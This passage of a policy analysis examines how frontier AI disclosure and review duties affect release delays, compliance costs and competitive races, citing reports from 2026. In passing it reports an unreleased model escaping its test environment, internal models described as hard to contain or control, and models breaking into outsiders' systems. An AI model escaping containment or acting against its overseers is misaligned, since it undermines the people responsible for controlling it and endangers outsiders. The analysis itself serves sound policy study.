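When a model is used internally, the review has no launch work to overlap with, so barring staff from using Egret until the review ended would delay Larkspur's use by the full four weeks. A duty only to send a notice would cause no delay. This is a strong argument for requiring notice rather than approval for ordinary internal use. The argument is weaker when a company wants to give a model control of its security systems, because a four-week delay may then be justified.

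#### When the model changes midway

So far Egret has stayed the same throughout the review. Suppose instead that the review starts at the end of week 8, and two weeks later the reviewers find that Egret will help an attacker who rewords a request. Larkspur retrains the model during week 11 while the reviewers wait. What happens next depends on the rule:

| What the reviewers do after the retraining | When they finish | Delay |
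|---|---|---|
| Start again | End of week 15 | Three weeks |
| Repeat one week of affected tests, then do the remaining two weeks | End of week 14 | Two weeks |
| Do only the remaining two weeks | End of week 13 | One week |

Starting again gives the most reliable result, but it punishes Larkspur for fixing the fault. A developer that expected this might leave smaller faults unfixed until after release. Doing only the remaining tests is quickest, but half the results would describe a version that no customer will get, and a developer could abuse the rule by submitting a safer version first. Repeating only the affected tests seems the best compromise. The reviewers should decide which tests those are, because Larkspur has $11.5 million a week at stake if it earns as much as the company in the earlier example.

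Counting the whole delay as a burden of regulation would be unfair, because without the review Larkspur would have released the model with the fault.

### Evidence from real schedules

Nobody seems to have compared the time between releases before and after the disclosure laws took effect. The limited evidence available comes mostly from OpenAI.

When no rule sets a minimum, companies can cut testing short. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's models had only days, while earlier testers had months. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes accusations from the same month that the company had lowered its safety standards to release faster and had failed to publish timely reports on its tests. GPT-4 had spent six months in internal use before its release. A recommended period of 20 business days would have made little difference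 to GPT-4's schedule but a large difference to that of a model whose testers had a week.

In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, customer by customer, because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A staged release costs a company less than a complete stop because some customers can start using the model at once. Anthropic had voluntarily done something similar with Mythos Preview. TechTarget reports that in early June the company gave about 150 more organisations access while still withholding the model from the public.

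*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to TechSpot, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. It also suspended research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then let some of it resume under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed new safeguards to early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might cross the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework.

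In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

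The pauses and the shelved release are good evidence that safety work can delay a frontier model by weeks. They are weak evidence that disclosure causes delay, because OpenAI was applying its own safety standards rather than meeting a duty to publish, and no release waited for a report to be finished. Disclosure could still cause delay indirectly, since a company that has to publish a bad test result has a reason to fix the problem first, though legislators who favour disclosure would presumably consider that delay a success.

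Business customers may not mind a short review much. According to TechTarget, Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of the security firm EdgeRunner AI, thinks one is often worthwhile for them if it makes a product more secure or reliable. George Ng of GGWP, a content-moderation company, expects little effect on most business users, because they already have highly capable models for everyday work such as document review.

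### Do the rules favour large companies?

Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. According to The Future Society's figures, compliance would cost 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations, 0.42% at 10^25 and 1.34% at 10^24. The share for the smallest of these models is about 19 times the share for the largest. Without thresholds, the complaint that disclosure duties protect large companies would be strong.

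The thresholds largely shield small companies from these costs. An ordinary start-up can't afford a training run large enough to bring it under the state laws, and a company that can afford one still owes only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million a year. The Commerce Department reasoned similarly about its 2024 rule, finding that all the companies above its thresholds were "well-resourced technology companies" and that small businesses would see no significant effect. The EU's lower threshold covers smaller developers, but the AI Office can exempt a model.

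The argument is stronger for a young company with a lot of capital and few customers. If a company has $100 million in revenue and spends $2 billion a year on AI, a $1.5 million compliance bill is less than 0.1% of that spending. But during a four-week delay, the company would spend about $38 million a week and may have no older product to sell, while a large competitor can keep selling last year's model. Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet, one of the executives TechTarget interviewed, also said that established developers can absorb review periods more easily.

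The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting duties could burden open-source projects disproportionately, because these projects don't fit the usual ideas of who owns or possesses a model. For a project that pays for its own frontier training run, the problem is mainly deciding who signs the form. It could be more serious for a start-up that adapts somebody else's open model. California counts later modifications together with the original training run. If a court included an original run by another company, the start-up could become a frontier developer after spending a few thousand dollars. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and they could rule it out by adding one sentence to the statute.

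At present, large companies benefit most clearly from secrecy about the voluntary US review. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish its framework. The White House had previewed it to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows what reviewers will ask for can prepare early and start the review in week 8. A newcomer that first sees the requirements when its model is ready may have to start in week 12 and lose the full four weeks. Publishing the procedures while keeping the tests classified would remove that difference at almost no cost.

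## How disclosure duties affect a race between developers

A four-week delay matters more to a developer when a competitor is close behind. Fear of losing the lead has already influenced American policy. President Trump withdrew an earlier version of the June 2026 executive order amid concerns that it could hinder US competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

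Disclosure can also affect a race by telling developers more about their rivals, and better-informed developers don't always behave more safely.

### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a mathematical race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Its variables are:

- *n*, the number of teams
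- *c*, a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (the higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking)
- *s*, the safety level the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1

Precautions slow a team down, so a team with capability *c* and safety level *s* scores *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

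The teams settle on safety levels where no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

1. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning.
2. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
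3. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*.
4. The leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is above 1.

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, its safety level is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. The same team wins in both cases, but it takes a much bigger risk to stay ahead of a close rival.

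The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race between two teams. The percentages are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
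| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. But developers already know a good deal about their own models, so a disclosure law can only move them from knowing their own capability (fourth column) to knowing everyone's (fifth column). This change increases the danger in two rows and reduces it in one. A developer that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so a reckless developer wins only if all of them are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever the second developer is close, however strong both are.

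#### When luck matters

In this race the highest score always wins, which is rarely true of research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a version with two competing states. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus the other state's and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95%.

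One analysis found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. In its plotted example, the switch comes at *m* = 6. When luck plays a bigger part, cutting corners adds little to a developer's chance of winning, and rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

In another version of the race model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous. A careful competitor bears all of the delay from its precautions but controls only part of the risk. This version fits AI better than the one in which only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, since models from several companies broke into outsiders' systems in 2026.

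Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War cases to illustrate how information affects a race. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in October 1957, was a real, public demonstration by a close rival. The United States gave new priority to its own delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later.

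These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since a historian could probably find others that fit less well. Still, the missile case is a warning about secrecy. An accurate disclosure could have calmed the race that the boast helped to start, and rivals who can't see what an AI developer has may likewise assume the worst.

### Disclosing capability and disclosing safety practice

These results all concern capability. A developer can also disclose its safety practices, which gives rivals a different kind of information. The specimen notice for Heron covers both capability, with the number of successful network attacks and the share of research done by agents, and safety practice, with the share of code changes that staff reviewed and the engineers' power to stop every run.

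In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also took their opponent's earlier choices into account. If companies behave similarly, a disclosure that shows a company how far behind it is could make it less careful, while one that shows the leader taking precautions could make it more careful. The participants had far less at stake than company directors do, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size.

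Disclosing safety practice can also make carelessness unprofitable. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which developers divide a market in proportion to their speed, but one that skips precautions may be found out and lose all its customers. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and precautions cost 5% of the market's value, two careful developers each earn 50% − 5% = 45%. If one becomes careless, it takes 60% of the market and saves the cost of precautions. On average, it earns more this way only if the chance of exposure is below 25%, because 60% × 0.75 = 45%.

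Disclosure can raise that chance, but the penalty in this example comes from customers. A company that uses a model only internally has no customers for that model to lose, although buyers of its other products might leave. Without some penalty, disclosing a bad practice could spread it. If competitors learned that Larkspur reviews only 6% of its agents' code changes, some might decide they review too many of their own.

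The obvious compromise is to publish safety practices and report most facts about capability to a regulator in confidence. Competitors would then know roughly as much about each other's strength as before, which would mostly avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The regulator could still correct a false rumour that a company was far ahead. However, the two kinds of information overlap. A developer that announces extra safeguards because its model reached a cyber threshold also tells its rivals something about the model's capability.

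### Two developers six weeks apart

Suppose developer A has a model ready to release today and developer B will have an equally good one ready in six weeks. A new duty requires a four-week wait before release.

| Who has to wait | A releases | B releases | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Now | Week 6 | Six weeks |
| Both, for four weeks | Week 4 | Week 10 | Six weeks |
| Only A, for four weeks | Week 4 | Week 6 | Two weeks |
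| Both, but B overlaps three of the weeks with launch work | Week 4 | Week 7 | Three weeks |

The equal duty delays both releases without changing A's lead. But the same rule may delay A longer than B, as in the last row, where B has had time to prepare.

The duty delays only release, so A's staff can use the new model in their research while they wait. If it makes their research 1.5 times as fast as the older model did, they do six weeks' work in four weeks, a gain of two weeks. A would have made this gain without the duty, because it would have used the model internally anyway. But the duty prevents B's engineers from using A's model in their own work or studying how it behaves for four more weeks.

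By week 6, when B's model is ready, A has done nine weeks' worth of research. B can now work at the faster pace too and do the same research in six weeks. A is therefore still six calendar weeks ahead, though that lead now represents more progress.

#### Delaying internal use

Suppose instead that the law makes only A wait four weeks before using the new model for research. A's staff keep working with the older model and lose two weeks' worth of progress, which they can make up in about nine days once they have the new model. A's research lead falls from six weeks to about 4.7 weeks. A unilateral wait before internal use therefore shortens A's lead less than the same wait before release.

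In general, if a new model makes research *g* times as fast, waiting *W* days shortens the lead by *W* × (*g* − 1)/*g* days. A 60-day wait shortens it by 20 days if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and by 40 days if it makes research three times as fast, which is nearly all of A's six-week lead. The more a model speeds up research, the harder the wait is to accept and the more dangerous the model may be.

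A company's research continues during a four-week wait before public release, so its tenth release is four weeks late, just like its first. If it must wait before internal use, the company loses some research progress with every new model, and these losses accumulate.

### Do the duties hand the lead to somebody else?

Opponents argue that disclosure duties slow careful developers and let others take the lead. For that to happen, the burden must be large, it must fall more heavily on the leader than on its rivals, and the rivals must not take similar precautions.

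#### How much a delay costs

The paperwork costs a frontier developer little, and most current duties don't delay a model's release. Recent voluntary delays have been longer than any wait a disclosure law now requires. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

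A leading developer evidently thought it could tolerate a six-week delay. It is too early to know whether it will lose its position as a result, and a company may accept a delay it controls but not one that an official can extend.

Developers also lose more progress to a delay than they used to. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so a four-week stop would now forgo about eight weeks of progress at the old pace. A competitor that had accelerated equally would also gain more ability in the same four weeks than it would have before.

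How much more is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team worked for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. But its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be typical of research.

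METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). That is the effect of all the AI help Anthropic has. One new model probably adds less than that to what its predecessor already provided, so the figure of 1.5 in the example of A and B is likely somewhat high for now.

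The acceleration is also a reason to disclose more often, because a quarterly report now has to cover roughly as much progress as a half-yearly one did. But publishing evidence of acceleration carries a risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect competitors who foresee rapid progress to see small leads as more decisive, and public information about capability does the most harm when they do. Anthropic's reason for its redactions, that the evidence could help competitors speed up, is therefore partly a safety argument, though it also suits the company.

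#### China and relocation

A disclosure duty that starts at release can apply to anyone who sells in the market, including foreign companies. It is harder to apply a duty equally if it starts with internal use, because American officials can't inspect a laboratory in China. The objection that disclosure duties favor foreign rivals is therefore stronger against disclosure before release than against the laws already in force.

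How much disclosure duties affect the race depends on the size of the American lead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. That is a big disadvantage in training and running frontier models, but comparing two sites doesn't measure how far behind Chinese models are.

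Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's argument that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing China down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is less confident. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

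Their disagreement is about years, while a disclosure duty delays a developer by days or weeks, so neither position implies that a notice would delay the United States too much. It is less clear whether the same is true of a long review before internal use. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If China fitted that description, a duty that let it catch up could increase the danger, and legislators would have reason to keep any wait much shorter than the US lead.

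Companies could also move to escape a duty. There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer relocating to avoid a disclosure law, though most of these laws are too new for that to prove much. If a duty depends on sales in a place, a company that moved its head office away would still be covered as long as it sold there. A duty on internal use is easier to avoid, since the company could run its unreleased models elsewhere and still release them everywhere. Leaving one American state would be fairly easy, but leaving the country would mean finding new data centres, chips and skilled staff under another government's rules. This is a good argument for placing duties on internal use in federal law.

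#### Whether rivals reciprocate

People who claim that restraint is self-defeating usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. It mainly argues that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race, so neither can treat the other's behaviour as fixed. It also argues that people overestimate the gains from winning and underestimate the risks of hurrying. The experiment on falling behind supports the claim that competitors react to each other, but such reactions also mean that carelessness can spread.

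There is some evidence that good practice spreads among frontier companies. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins after OpenAI had published its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, because it justifies building frontier AI at a company founded to make it safer. Mowshowitz suspects that candidates may name a practice partly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, but still thinks the effects are usually good.

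Competition also limits how far a company will go alone. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace. A legal duty applies to every company it covers, whether or not the others would cooperate voluntarily, so the gap between Anthropic's wait and the recommended one supports legislation at least as much as it supports giving up.

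### The incentive to keep models internal

Disclosure duties may also affect which models developers release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

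Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers but does little against theft, sabotage or a model that escapes control. It also leaves the company with a powerful tool that nobody else has. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility begins in training.

Developers still have a strong commercial reason to release models, because customers pay for them and training is expensive. But developers can also benefit from a model they haven't released. It can speed up their research, and Kwon and Casper describe such automated expertise as an advantage too valuable for competing companies to give up. It can also produce work that the company publishes or sells. For example, an unreleased Claude model helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems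 in mathematics.

A disclosure duty that applies only at release burdens companies that release a model but not those that keep it internal. A transparency report takes too little work to change many decisions by itself. A review that delayed release for months but left internal use unrestricted could change some, especially if staff were already nervous about release. Requiring a notice when internal use begins would remove most of that difference in burden, because the company would have to report on the model to the regulator whether or not it released it.

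According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models while its safety measures catch up. It has also postponed the full internal deployment of one, so it doesn't seem so far to be simply shifting risks from public release to internal use. Outsiders know about both decisions only because the company chose to announce them.

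### Proposals to slow down together

If a duty is less of a burden when competitors share it, the same should be true of a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In a November essay, Amodei turned this call into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to set the pace of frontier development as a whole.

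#### The waiting period

Amodei wants a speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days, to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one faster than people can check the results. Under Anthropic's own 14-day version, staff may presumably still use the new model for other work, such as finding security flaws.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They found that a 60-day wait on each model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is also why A lost little of its lead in the example. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce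 the risk, and the proposed wait would add about a third of a year. The forecast depends on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself, but the mechanism is plausible.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticises Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model starts changing the next one. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that AI would need six more generations once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and says it may lengthen it. Even a short wait also gives evaluators a fixed period to test the model.

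A waiting period works only if competitors believe everyone is observing it. A company would have to disclose when it finished training each model and when staff first used it for research. These dates would reveal little about the model's capabilities. But developers retrain internal models continuously, so a company could dispute when training ended or call a strong new version an update. Anthropic's commitment covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", but it isn't clear who decides which models do.

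#### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models may become instead of how soon developers may use them. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

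OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its predictions of text.

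The proposal would require rivals, or somebody they trust, to know how capable each company's models are. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, this knowledge could be dangerous if two companies learned that their models were close in capability. An enforceable limit would change that, because neither company could win by cutting corners to exceed it. A voluntary limit would give much less protection, and it would be safer for a regulator or an evaluator to collect the capability figures until the companies had good reason to trust each other.

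#### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, since large developers can afford audits more easily than newcomers, and Amodei runs one of the companies that would help write the rules. Anthropic's draft bill would also have overridden some state laws.

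But the waiting period would probably not protect the leaders. If a law used Anthropic's wording, a company catching up with the frontier would not have to wait, because its model would not advance the frontier. Only the leader, A, would wait, which would shorten its lead. In the November essay, Amodei also opposes broad limits on state regulation and says that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. The charge of protecting the leaders is more convincing against expensive audits than against the waiting period.

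Antitrust law is a practical obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, because an agreement between competitors to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict supply. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

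The antitrust suit faces a difficulty if it rests mainly on public statements asking for government action. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law generally doesn't stop competitors from campaigning together for legislation. Private talks about release dates would be much riskier. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain between states in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A similar bargain between companies might also be much riskier, because the laggard would be promising not to compete.

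A statute largely avoids this problem because a company that obeys a waiting period or files a notice with a regulator is following the law, not an agreement with its rivals. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation may become somewhat more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may not welcome it.
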